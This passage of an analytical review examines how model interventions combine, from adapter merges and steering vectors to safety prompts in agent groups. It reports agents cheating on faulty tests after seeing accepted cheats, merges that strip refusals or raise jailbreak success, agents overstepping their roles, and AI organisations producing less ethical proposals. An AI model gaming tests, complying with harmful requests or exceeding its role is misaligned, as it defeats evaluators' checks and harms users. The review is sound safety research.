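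Combining seven strengths of the code adapter with seven of the safety adapter, including zero for each, gives a 7 by 7 grid of models. One is the base model, twelve have only one adapter, and 36 have both. The researchers include the single-adapter models because an adapter at strength 0.6 may have much more or much less than 60% of its full effect. They forecast the model with code at 0.6 and safety at 0.8 from the measured behaviour of code alone at 0.6 and safety alone at 0.8, so they don't mistake a nonlinear effect of either adapter for an interaction between the two.

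They make the forecast in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each token before it converts them into probabilities:

forecast logit = logit with A alone + logit with B alone − base logit

After conversion, the forecast probability of each token is proportional to

(probability with A alone × probability with B alone) / base probability

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.5, and either adapter alone raises that to 0.8. The forecast for both adapters together is proportional to 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 for the first token and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08 for the second, or 94% and 6% after normalizing. This extends the log-odds forecast from one event to a whole vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues present the log-odds scale as a choice.

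If the merged model actually gives the first token 90%, the two adapters interact. Zhu and colleagues measure the gap between the forecast and the actual output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. Here the merged model is 0.0029 away from the forecast and 0.102 away from the base model. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.9%, so the interaction is small compared with the total change from the merge. For real models, they average each divergence over 60 prompts and all 36 interior points before dividing, and call the result the interaction ratio.

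A ratio of 2.9% is hard to judge by itself because hardly anything in a neural network adds exactly, so the main result is a comparison of the code–safety pair with the code–maths pair. Both pairs contain the same trained code adapter, so any difference between their ratios must come from the other member. The researchers also rescaled all the vectors to the same length, because a short vector barely changes the model and would look additive for that reason alone.

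### The same merge on different prompts

On code prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an interaction ratio of 8.5% for code merged with safety and 2.5% for code merged with maths, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. On maths prompts, the difference between the same merged models was 0.1 percentage points.

| Prompts | Contrast in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +6.0 | 4.1 to 7.9 |
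| General instructions | +7.6 | 5.6 to 9.7 |
| Maths | +0.1 | −0.8 to 0.9 |
| Public code problems, as published | +6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| The same problems in the training template | +0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| The same problems in an unfamiliar chat template | +12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The last three rows use the same problems. A template is fixed text around a request that marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins, and the adapters were trained with only one. When the problems were put in that template, the contrast shrank to a twentieth of its size. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that a different chat template would also shrink the contrast, but it grew. Developers usually evaluate a model in the format they trained it on, so an ordinary evaluation could have found no problem with this merge.

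The contrast on code prompts appeared in more than one model. It was 9.5 points in a 7-billion-parameter model, 4.9 in a model from a different family (Llama), and 4.4 in a small model when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights instead of using adapters.

Adding a random direction of the same length to a code vector produced a ratio of only 0.1% to 0.5%, so the interference between trained adapters isn't just an effect of disturbing the weights. The highest average on code prompts, 9.3%, came from merging two adapters for the same task that differed only in their random seed. The researchers had expected such pairs to be nearly additive. They point out that this merge roughly doubles one vector, so the figure combines interference between two vectors with the nonlinearity in the effect of one.

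The ratio covers only the first token after the prompt. Over whole reference answers, the contrast was smaller for public code problems (3.7 points) and no longer zero for maths (1.9 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.9). The most familiar measure, the share of programming problems solved, was too noisy to be conclusive. For this measure, Zhu and colleagues compared the size of the usual difference in differences between the two pairs. On one benchmark of 164 problems, the contrast was 4.1 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6. They describe such benchmarks as blind to the interference, but it would be fairer to say that 164 problems and three seeds are too few to distinguish no interference from a good deal of it.

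### How far the results generalise

Before training two new adapters, one for summarisation and one for translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted which pairs would interfere most. They expected a high ratio when either new adapter was combined with the safety or general-instruction adapter, and a low ratio when it was combined with the maths adapter. In all eight comparisons between a pair predicted to be high and a pair predicted to be low, the first had the higher ratio when results were averaged over six kinds of prompt.

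The eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the pairs share adapters. The researchers therefore counted the ways they could have assigned the original four tasks to their predicted groups. Of the twelve possible assignments, only the actual one gets all eight pairs right, so the exact p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest this design could have produced. When the results are split by type of prompt, the predictions were right every time on instruction, safety and summarisation, but only half the time on code and three times out of eight on maths.

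Three seeds are also too few for a one-sided sign test to reach significance, since p = 1/8 even when all three agree in direction. The intervals in the table are narrow mainly because there were 60 prompts per seed. More prompts would make the measurements of these adapters more precise, but would not help estimate how much a fourth training run would differ.

The interpretation of the ratio is less certain than the measurements. On maths prompts, the interaction was still more than twice as large for code with safety as for code with maths (0.0055 against 0.0023). The contrast in the ratio vanished because the total change was also more than twice as large. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a companion paper by the first author, finds a stronger case of this in the template result. The training template raised the total change about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32,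 while the interaction stayed as large as before or grew. Judging by the ratio alone, the interference would seem to have gone, but the interaction was small only relative to the adapters' separate effects, which had become much stronger in that format.

Zhu also tested whether the interaction causes bad merges to fail. The interaction at a layer is the difference in differences of the activations there. Subtracting it while the model runs sets the layer's activations to their values under the additive forecast. In merges whose performance had collapsed, this recovered almost none of the loss, and at most 4% at 7 billion parameters. The damage came from the separate vectors at the strengths used, and it remained even when their effects were made additive.

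Zhu also found that the training template lowered the ratio when two vectors were present, but with six vectors the ratio under the same template was 0.82 instead of 0.003, so results for pairs didn't extend to larger sets. Rounding error can also dominate the method's results, because the calculation subtracts large numbers that are almost equal. At the number precision common in training, rounding error made up 75% to 90% of one estimate of the interaction that layers create.

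### Merges that involve safety training

The "safety" adapter in those experiments was named after its training data. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the merged models complied with harmful requests. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, did test safety behaviour, using two fine-tunes of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-step scale, and the other to refuse adversarial requests. They merged the two at equal weights, using four standard methods.

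| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| **Grading only** | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| **Refusal only** | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| **Plain average** | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| **TIES-Merging** | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The other two methods gave similar results. The merged models refused 81.2% and 85.3% of attacks and graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the models were probably refusing to grade, or at least not giving a usable grade. A developer who checked only how often the models refused attacks would have concluded that the merge had worked.

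The two task vectors were almost exactly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, so opposed directions don't explain the loss. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. The refusal data were also about 29 times as large, so Choudhary and colleagues trained a second refusal model on a matched 9,000 examples. The plain average still graded only 10.5% correctly and now refused 58.8% of attacks. One of the four methods, which randomly drops entries before applying TIES, shifted the opposite way, grading 20.0% correctly and refusing 29.2% of attacks. Choudhary and colleagues take this as support for the role of length, but the second refusal model was also weaker by itself, at 77.0%, so the rerun changed both the vector's length and the model's strength.

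Nobody also measured the grading vector alone at half strength, which the 7 by 7 grid would have included. An equal-weight average adds each vector at half strength, while the separate scores come from full strength. If the grading vector needs nearly all its strength to work, dilution accounts for part of the loss, and the refusal vector causes less of it than the table suggests.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how merging a skill into a safety-trained model affects its refusals. They sent each model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. The unmerged Qwen, Llama and Mistral models gave harmful answers to 20%, 17% and 48% of the requests, respectively. Merging in a maths adapter lowered the rate in Qwen and Llama, to 9% and 7% at best, and raised it in Mistral. Most of the apparent improvement was an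 artefact of how the judges scored copyright requests. Merging in a fine-tune whose refusals had been removed raised the rate in all three models, to as much as 61% in Qwen.

Results on fixed requests poorly predicted how models would respond to attacks that search for wording the model will accept. On a sample of 50 requests, such an attack succeeded against the Qwen maths merges 28% to 38% of the time and against the Llama merges at most 12% of the time, though both had looked safe on fixed requests. The attack succeeded 48% of the time against Qwen without any merge, so the weakness came from the base model rather than the maths adapter. Likewise, a set of public jailbreak prompts worked on 60% of requests to a merged Gemma model and on 64% of requests to the original. Tracing the weakness to the base model required testing the unmerged model under the same attack.

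The combined effect of harmful training can also exceed the sum of the separate effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed total amount of bad advice. Spreading that amount over four domains caused more misbehaviour on unrelated questions than merging separately trained changes could account for. Training on several domains together is a different intervention from adding their task vectors afterwards.

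### The order of changes

Adding task vectors gives the same weights in any order, but many changes to a model aren't additions. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied pairs of changes one after the other, in both orders, for 417 combinations in all. The changes were edits to single facts, unlearning of hazardous knowledge, and compression, which either deletes weights or stores them with fewer bits. For each criterion, such as whether an edited fact survives, they report the error in the better order and the gap between the two orders. (Their printed formula for the error uses the worse order, but their description and tables fit the better one.)

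The order in which two interventions were applied sometimes changed the score by the maximum possible amount. LoRA edits combined with gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method, scored a perfect 1.0 in one order and 0 in the other. With a more careful unlearning method, the order changed the score of the same edits by less than 0.01. The best order also varied between methods with the same purpose. GPTQ and AWQ both compress a model by storing its weights in four bits, but it was better to edit first with GPTQ and to compress first with AWQ. With GPTQ, LoRA edits scored about 0.58 when editing came first and about 0.21 when compression came first.

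A general knowledge test showed almost none of this interference. For one combination of editing and pruning, the order in which they were applied changed the score on the edits by 0.24 but barely changed the score on the general test. Compression caused interference most often, and it tended to weaken edits and make unlearning harder. This matters in practice for agents because many developers test an intervention on a full-precision model and then run a compressed copy to save money.

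### Two steering vectors at once

The simplest way to steer two traits is to add both vectors to the activations. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) describes two reasons why this goes wrong. First, one vector may be longer than the other and dominate it. In one layer of a small Llama model, the lengths differed by a factor of up to 2.8. Second, the vectors may point in partly similar or partly opposite directions. In the same model, the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine of 0.46, and those for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45.

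If two vectors of length 1 overlap with a cosine of −0.45, adding both moves the activation only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each, about half the intended push. With a cosine of 0.46, the activation moves 1.46 along each, which may be enough to garble the text. A developer could adjust the strengths to correct for this, but every new vector changes the correction for all the others.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made steering vectors for 36 writing traits, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, and tuned each one alone. They then applied the vectors two at a time. An automated judge scored how strongly each trait showed, from 0 to 100, and how coherent the text was. The table gives the average change in trait score compared with using each vector alone.

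| Way of combining | Llama: trait score | Llama: coherence | Qwen: trait score | Qwen: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −15.7 | 56.0 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Each vector at its own layer | −18.9 | 47.7 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | −19.9 | 65.0 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | −25.7 | 94.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | −22.7 | 87.6 | −20.1 | 75.9 |

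Single-trait scores averaged about 75, and every method lost at least 15 points from them. The methods that lost least on Llama also produced text below the researchers' coherence threshold of 75. With four vectors on a writing task, most methods produced text that showed the traits barely or not at all. Some of that further loss is again due to dilution, because the equal-length method divides a fixed strength among all the vectors, so going from two vectors to four halves the strength of each. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the fixed strength would have to rise with the number of traits.

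Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, report more hopeful results. They steered the language of the answer, its brevity and the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. They searched for a good layer and strength for each attribute, then added the steering vectors at those separate layers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the compliance vector at layer 14. Steering language and compliance together worked in all four models they tried, with a higher average joint score than a prompt that asked for both. Steering language and brevity together generally did worse than prompting. Steering all three attributes beat prompting in every model, though results varied more between languages.

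The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since they measured success differently. Subbiah and colleagues compared each trait's score under the combined vectors with its score under a single vector, which is close to a test of interference. Kang and colleagues compared a pair of vectors with a prompt. A prompt is a weak baseline when the model has learned to refuse the request, so the two vectors could weaken each other considerably and still outperform it.

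Separate layers can't fully explain the better result either, because Subbiah and colleagues also used them, on the same Llama model, and lost 18.9 points. But they considered only layers 16 and 20, and when two traits had the same best layer, they moved one vector down by a single layer. Kang and colleagues put their vectors much further apart. A language and a refusal habit may also be easier to combine than two writing styles. No experiment has yet varied the traits and the layers separately. For now, a developer has reason to search for a layer and a strength for each vector, and then to measure each effect again with the other vector present.

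Kang and colleagues found that their language and compliance vectors were almost orthogonal, while language and brevity overlapped slightly in later layers. From this they conjecture that near-orthogonal vectors compose better. The evidence from merging is mixed. Random directions composed almost additively, as the conjecture predicts, but Choudhary and colleagues' vectors were nearly orthogonal and one skill was still lost. Zhu and colleagues found that simple summaries of the weights did not predict which new pairs would interfere.

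### From one model to a group

Several of these methods work just as well when the two interventions are in different agents. The most useful is the explicit forecast, built from the effect of each intervention alone at the same strength it will have in the full team. The merging experiments also show the value of a matched comparison. If a team with a treated coder and a treated reviewer departs from its forecast, it helps to know whether a team with the same treated coder departs as much when the planner is treated instead of the reviewer, or when the reviewer gets a random vector of equal length.

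The interaction's dependence on inputs and format is likely to matter more in a group than in one model. Zhu and colleagues used fixed prompts, so both adapters received the same text in every cell. In a team, other agents write much of each agent's prompt. For example, a system prompt that makes the planner write numbered security requirements changes the content and format of what the reviewer reads, and the reviewer's steering vector may have a stronger or weaker effect on that kind of text. The tester therefore needs to run the comparison with the team's own messages and on the kinds of task the team will do in use, because finding no interaction on bug fixes is only weak evidence that there will be none on new features.

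The geometry does not carry over to a population, because the vectors of separate agents are never added together. Two coders who each write half of a program can benefit from having the same adapter, even though the cosine between their interventions is 1. Orthogonal vectors can clash badly if one makes the coder write longer explanations and the other makes the reviewer reject anything long.

Interventions can still interfere with each other inside a single model when one agent has more than one. A reviewer with both an adapter and a steering vector may lose part of one intervention's effect even before it reads the coder's work. The developer can check for this by testing the reviewer alone on saved drafts with neither intervention, with each one separately, and with both. This takes far fewer resources than detecting the interference in runs of the whole team.

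## Experiments that treated agents in one group differently

A full test of whether two agents' interventions interact needs groups in which neither agent is treated, only the first is, only the second is, and both are. A smaller design varies how many agents receive the same intervention and checks whether each additional treated agent changes the outcome by the same amount.

### A safety prompt for some of ten agents

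*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) used the design that needs fewer resources, with groups of ten agents all running on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents played residents of a closed facility. Over 15 turns, they came under growing pressure to take part in coercive acts, such as sexual disclosures and a vote to expel somebody into freezing weather. In Study 1, Fukui gave 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 agents, chosen at random, a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests and resist group pressure. The rest had only the model's ordinary training, and no agent could see which others had the prompt. Fukui ran each version 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, but always kept the system prompt in English.

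Fukui scored each run with an index of "collective pathology":

index = z(private thought) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z is the share of messages with that feature, measured in standard deviations from an average. Fukui treats a higher index as worse. If the agents' effects add, treating k agents shifts the mean by k times the average effect of treating one, so the means plotted against k fall on a straight line. The table compares the five means in each language with a straight line from the first to the last.

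| Agents with the prompt | Japanese mean | Japanese line | English mean | English line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.52 | −0.52 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | −0.34 | −0.22 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

Treating all ten agents lowered the index by 2.49 in English (p < .001) but raised it by 1.52 in Japanese (p = .038). Fukui found no significant departure from a straight line in either set of means.

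That is only weak support for additivity. A developer who measured only the first two treated agents in English would find an effect of −0.95 and, multiplying by five, forecast −4.76 for all ten. The measured effect was 2.27 smaller in magnitude. But based on the standard deviations Fukui reports, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about −1.3 to 5.8, so the data are compatible with no interaction and also with one larger than the whole effect of the prompt. The drop per added agent in English was 0.48, then 0.07, 0.16 and 0.41. It shrinks once and then grows, which doesn't fit Fukui's description of the results as diminishing returns.

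A straight line could also hide interactions between particular agents. The ten characters include a nurse, a former soldier and a former teacher, and Fukui varied which of them received the prompt. The nurse and the soldier might reinforce each other while another pair interferes, and the averages would still fall on a line.

Fukui attributes the Japanese result to conformity. About 89% of protective statements in Japanese appealed to the group, such as "let's support each other", compared with about 41% in English. The Japanese share was the same with and without the prompt, but the number of group-oriented words in the conversations for every reference to an individual rose from 27 when no agent had the prompt to 181 when all ten had it. If talk of harmony makes it harder for anyone to object to a specific act, treated agents should do more damage together than their separate effects add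 up to, and the Japanese line should steepen as more agents are treated. The last two agents did produce the largest step, 0.75, but this is well within the noise.

### A second prompt and two other models

In Study 3, Fukui tried to break the conformity with a second prompt, which told agents to address people by name and say what each needed. In the first part of the study, the ten agents in a group all had the safety prompt alone, all had both prompts, or all had neither.

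| Prompts | Japanese mean | English mean |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.67 | 1.58 |
| Safety | −0.12 | −0.86 |
| Safety and naming (in Japanese) | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The Japanese-language agents used more names, but about 86% of their protective statements still appealed to the group. Their index went up, though the difference from the safety prompt alone was too uncertain to rely on (0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.41 to 1.16). In English, the naming prompt undid more than half of the safety prompt's benefit. Neither result measures an interaction between the prompts, because no group had the naming prompt without the safety prompt. Both prompts also acted on the same agents, so the experiment is closer to combining interventions in one model.

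In the second part, only two of the ten Japanese-speaking agents had both prompts. It isn't clear what the other eight had, because Fukui gives them the safety prompt in the methods section and no prompt in the supplement. The index was 0.46 in these groups, 0.22 in groups where two agents had only the safety prompt, and −0.67 in untreated groups. If the eight had the safety prompt, the first two kinds of group differ in the treatment of all ten agents. The two agents with both prompts scored much higher than the other eight (1.74 against 0.14, p = .054). The group's ratio of group words to individual references hardly changed (113 to 1, compared with 114 to 1), so the habit of using names apparently didn't spread.

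Study 4 repeated the two extremes, zero and ten treated agents, on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, with ten runs per cell. In English the index fell in both models, but the drop was significant only in GPT-4o-mini. In Japanese it fell slightly in both, and neither change was significant. So far, then, the Japanese reversal has appeared only in Llama. Study 4 had no mixed groups, so it can't show whether the agents' effects add up.

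### What the pathology index measures

In the abstract, Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered, but in the methods section describes Study 1 as exploratory and not preregistered. The main experiment confirmed none of the four hypotheses suggested by a pilot. The Japanese reversal was unexpected and had a p-value of .038, so it is important to see whether it replicates.

The Japanese index also rose in Fukui's later studies, but by less. In Study 3, it rose by 0.55 between no treated agents and ten, compared with 1.52 in Study 1. Study 2 covered 16 languages in 1,174 runs, with 0, 3, 5, 7 or 10 treated agents. In that study, the Japanese index rose by only 0.21 and peaked at seven agents. (The published list of changes gives 0.77 for Japanese, which doesn't match the means printed beside it.) The English index fell by 1.03 in Study 2, the same direction as in Study 1, but most of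 the drop came between seven agents and ten, whereas in Study 1 the first two agents had made the biggest difference.

It's also doubtful that the rise is harmful. In Study 2, the index was higher in eight languages with ten treated agents than with none. On average in those eight, private thought rose by 0.50 standard deviations, while sexual content fell by 0.23 and protective speech rose by 0.08. Two of the three components improved, and the index went up only because agents wrote more text in parentheses or between asterisks, which Fukui's program counts as private thought. The safety prompt encourages this, because it contains the instruction "Before every response, you must internally verify", followed by a list of checks, and an agent that obeys by writing the checks out raises its pathology score.

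All the components are keyword counts, so a refusal that names the act it refuses could count as sexual content. Fukui compared the counts with human labels on 200 messages and found good agreement, but a single entry in a word list can greatly change a result. The Japanese word for "everyone" ends in an honorific that the program counted as a reference to an individual. Correcting this raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio of group words to individual references from 1.4 to 1,555.

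The scoring can't have worked as Fukui describes either. Fukui reports computing z-scores for Studies 1 and 3 within each combination of condition and language, but that would make every mean in the tables above zero. The scores look more like they were standardised across all the conditions in each language. In the second part of Study 3, the three Japanese means add up to exactly zero, as they would under that method, and the only English group scored 0.000. Fukui takes the English zero as a sign that the second prompt did neither harm nor good in English, but a lone group standardised against itself always averages zero. If Study 1 used the same method, the opposite slopes are still meaningful, but a unit of the index may represent different amounts of behaviour in the two languages.

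Fukui also scored treated and untreated agents separately in mixed groups. This could have been the most useful part for studying composition, because a change in the untreated agents is a spillover. In Japanese, when half the group had the prompt, the treated agents scored higher than the untreated ones, at 0.28 against −0.71. Fukui writes that in English the treated agents consistently scored lower, but in the half-treated English groups they scored 0.90, against 0.13 for the others. A missing minus sign would explain this contradiction, though even then the two scores wouldn't average to the group's reported 0.10. The separate scores seem to be on a different scale from the group's, so readers can't calculate the spillover from them.

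### Permission from an accepted cheat

Vaid used a much clearer outcome, whether an agent's code cheats on a faulty test. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. In most experiments, Vaid left the live agents untreated and changed what they could see of their teammates' work. In the live teams, 94% of agents cheated when they could see a cheat that had been accepted, compared with 4% when their record held only honest work.

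One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in a planted record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase in an agent's cheating comes from the first teammate that cheats, so testing an intervention on one teammate at a time can greatly underestimate its benefit. Suppose a GPT-4.1 agent has three teammates that cheat, and a developer has an intervention that stops a teammate from cheating. Treating two of the three lowers the agent's own cheating rate from 94% to 86%, and treating all three lowers it to 9%. A developer who tested the intervention on one teammate at a time would see a benefit of at most 8 percentage points in each test. Adding those results would give a forecast of at most 24 points for treating all three, but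 the actual benefit is 85 points.

Vaid's explanation is that agents take the accepted label as a sign that the system tolerates the cheat. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activations of a small Llama model to recognise statements that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is being told that cheating is allowed, the cheat scored 0.49 with the accepted label and 0.35 without a label. The intervals for these two scores overlap a good deal, so this evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence.

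Permission can't fully explain the cheating, because the rate was still 68% after a reversal. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents can also learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Lone agents that saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet cheated in 12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 of 60 without it. An intervention that changes the labels would still let agents learn to cheat this way.

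Models differ sharply in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a group of such agents, there would be no cheating for a warning or a change of label to prevent, so a test would trivially find no interaction between the two interventions. How models compare may depend on the setting, though. Vaid mentions work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

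Vaid also found that the influence continues after the task ends. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Reusing agents from one run to the next would therefore carry the effects of one condition into another.

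### Warnings before and after acceptance

In another experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test in the team chat. Afterwards, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat accepted, and 20% if the cheat had no label. The accepted label also raises cheating when there is no warning, so these two rates don't show whether it removes most of the warning's effect.

Vaid doesn't give the no-warning rates for this experiment in the main text, but they can be estimated. When the cheat was accepted, the warning multiplied the odds of cheating by 0.14, which implies a cheating rate of about 97% without the warning. In a similar experiment with unlabelled cheats, a warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84.

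| | No warning | Warning | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted cheat** | about 97% | 82% | −15 | 0.14 |
| **Unlabelled cheat** | 64% | 21% | −43 | 0.15 |

In percentage points, the warning helped about three times as much before acceptance as after it. On the log-odds scale, there is no difference. But the experiment with one and two warnings also used unlabelled cheats, and there the first warning cut the odds by a factor of 18 instead of 7. With that comparison, warnings work better before acceptance on the log-odds scale too. In percentage points, the advice to warn early is sound with either comparison.

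These experiments cross a message with a label and direct both at a single live agent. Vaid came closest to treating two agents at once, in an experiment with four conditions: the cheating teammate endorsed the cheat in the chat, an honest teammate warned against it, both posted, or neither did. The endorsement alone made almost no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated, against 54 without it). The main text omits the result for both messages together. Even in that condition, the two teammates were planted, so neither could change its behaviour in response to the other.

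### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid's largest experiment had 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Another 64 planted agents submitted honest code and either stayed silent or posted warnings. The networks were either random or clustered, so that an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. None of the code was labelled.

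On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, it was 12% at that point. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. This comparison isn't randomised, because all the agents except the planted cheater chose whether to cheat. Cheating reached 34% in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, a difference the experiment had little power to detect. Each network had 191 live agents, but they influenced one another, so the experiment amounts to only 12 independent runs.

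Adding more warning agents would probably help less and less because of redundant protection, where one safeguard has already prevented what the next would have caught. On average, an agent had one or two of the 64 honest agents among its six neighbours. If warnings reach only neighbours, roughly four in five agents would already get at least one, and most additional warnings would go to agents that had already been warned. Vaid always used 64 honest agents, so this prediction is untested. None of the live agents cheated on the second problem, so an experiment on that problem alone would have found that warnings had no effect and therefore no interaction with anything else.

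### Several roles steered together

In a team with specialised roles, the effect of an intervention depends heavily on which agent gets it. Yang and colleagues counted how often each agent in ChatDev did another role's work over 2,000 tasks. The chief executive did so in 35.7% of tasks, the chief product officer in 31.9% and the code reviewer in 18.5%, which makes these three the bottleneck roles. None of the other three roles did so in more than 1.4% of tasks. A vector that kept the programmer in role could therefore hardly improve the team, however well it worked in a separate test.

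Yang and colleagues steered these same three roles, each with its own vector. On a different set of tasks, with all three vectors on, the number of oversteps fell from 987 to 132 and the average quality score rose from 0.76 to 0.84. This supports the claim that the fully treated team is better than the untreated one. But they never tested teams in which only one or two roles had a vector, so the results don't show whether the gains add up or whether one vector achieved nearly all of them.

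There is weak evidence that the vectors' effects overlap. If the three roles overstepped independently at the rates above, about 64% of tasks would contain at least one overstep, but in the untreated teams of the main experiment, 42.67% did. The tasks differ, so the main experiment's tasks may just have been easier. But the rate would also be lower if oversteps cluster, for instance because a chief executive that writes the product plan leads the product officer to do somebody else's work too. Then steering the chief executive alone would prevent some of the product officer's oversteps, and adding the second vector would prevent fewer oversteps than using it by itself. Running all eight combinations of steered and unsteered roles would show whether the effects overlap.

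*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) varied only one agent in a group solving puzzles together. This agent was an adviser, trained by different alignment methods, whose job was to make the group stop and reconsider without supplying the answer. Common alignment methods assume that an agent's action takes effect as chosen. Groups reached correct solutions more often with an adviser trained by a method that allowed for the group changing or ignoring its advice than with one trained by a common method.

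Their model of this is useful for composition even though they didn't test it that way. The probability that the group ends up taking action a is

P(a) = sum over a′ of (probability that the adviser proposes a′) × (probability that the group turns a′ into a)

Success depends on the adviser's behaviour multiplied by the group's, so changing both usually produces an interaction in percentage points. Suppose the adviser makes a good suggestion half the time, the group carries it out 60% of the time, and nothing else leads to success. The success rate is then 30%. Raising the adviser's rate to 70% gives 42%, and raising the group's rate to 80% gives 40%. Doing both gives 56%, which is 4 points above the additive forecast of 52%, because each improvement increases the gain from the other.

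### Steering one player or both

Sun and Zhang steered one player in a set of one-off economic games. In the Dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision, an altruism vector at strength 3 raised the model's average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. They never steered both players in the same game, though one of their games would suit that test well. In it, two players take fish from a lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. Steering one player to take less may save the stock or make no difference, depending on how much the other takes.

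Ong and colleagues steered both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the two exchange messages before each round. Of these researchers, only they crossed interventions on two live agents. They used vectors for five personality traits, each turned up or down, and paired one player's settings with the other's. When both players had the agreeableness vector, they served 60% fewer years in prison between them than two unsteered players.

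This joint effect is large, but Ong and colleagues don't state the total for one agreeable player and one unsteered player, so readers can't compare it with the separate effects. The rules of the game suggest that it would exceed their sum. Two players serve a total of six years in a round if both defect, five if one cooperates, and two if both cooperate. If unsteered players always defected and the vector made a steered player always cooperate, steering either player would cut the total by one year. The additive forecast for steering both would then be a cut of two years, but the actual cut would be four. The real players were less extreme, but probably not by much. No pair can serve less than two years a round, so a 60% cut means that the unsteered pairs served at least five.

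In that imagined game, neither player affects what the other does, so the whole interaction comes from how the game adds up the years. In the paired games, each player sees the other's past moves and might cooperate more with a partner that cooperates, so conformity or trust could increase the interaction. Exploitation could reduce it. In single-player tests, the agreeable player cooperated in a median of 44% of cases, up from zero, when its opponent always defected, and in the paired games agreeable players received the longest sentences. To separate these effects, a tester would need to record how often each player cooperates in all four cells, as well as the total years.

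## Forecasting a group from agents measured separately

Running a team with every combination of treated and untreated agents is expensive, so a developer would like to test each agent separately and calculate what the group will do. How each agent responds to other agents' behaviour can predict this well, if the test shows the agent what it will see in the group. How each agent behaves alone is a poor predictor.

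### One model, alone and in an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten, a client asks consultants for a business proposal, and the most profitable answer resembles conduct that a US regulator has punished. One client is a bank that earns most from poor borrowers who keep refinancing their loans. In the organisation, managers, specialists and interns email each other until a communication director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of roles and simulates the discussion before writing. The other two tasks are to program a news recommender and a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

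Automated judges scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the ten consulting tasks. Single agents refused more often, and refusals get nearly full marks, but removing every refusal still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one, also found the single agents' work more ethical.

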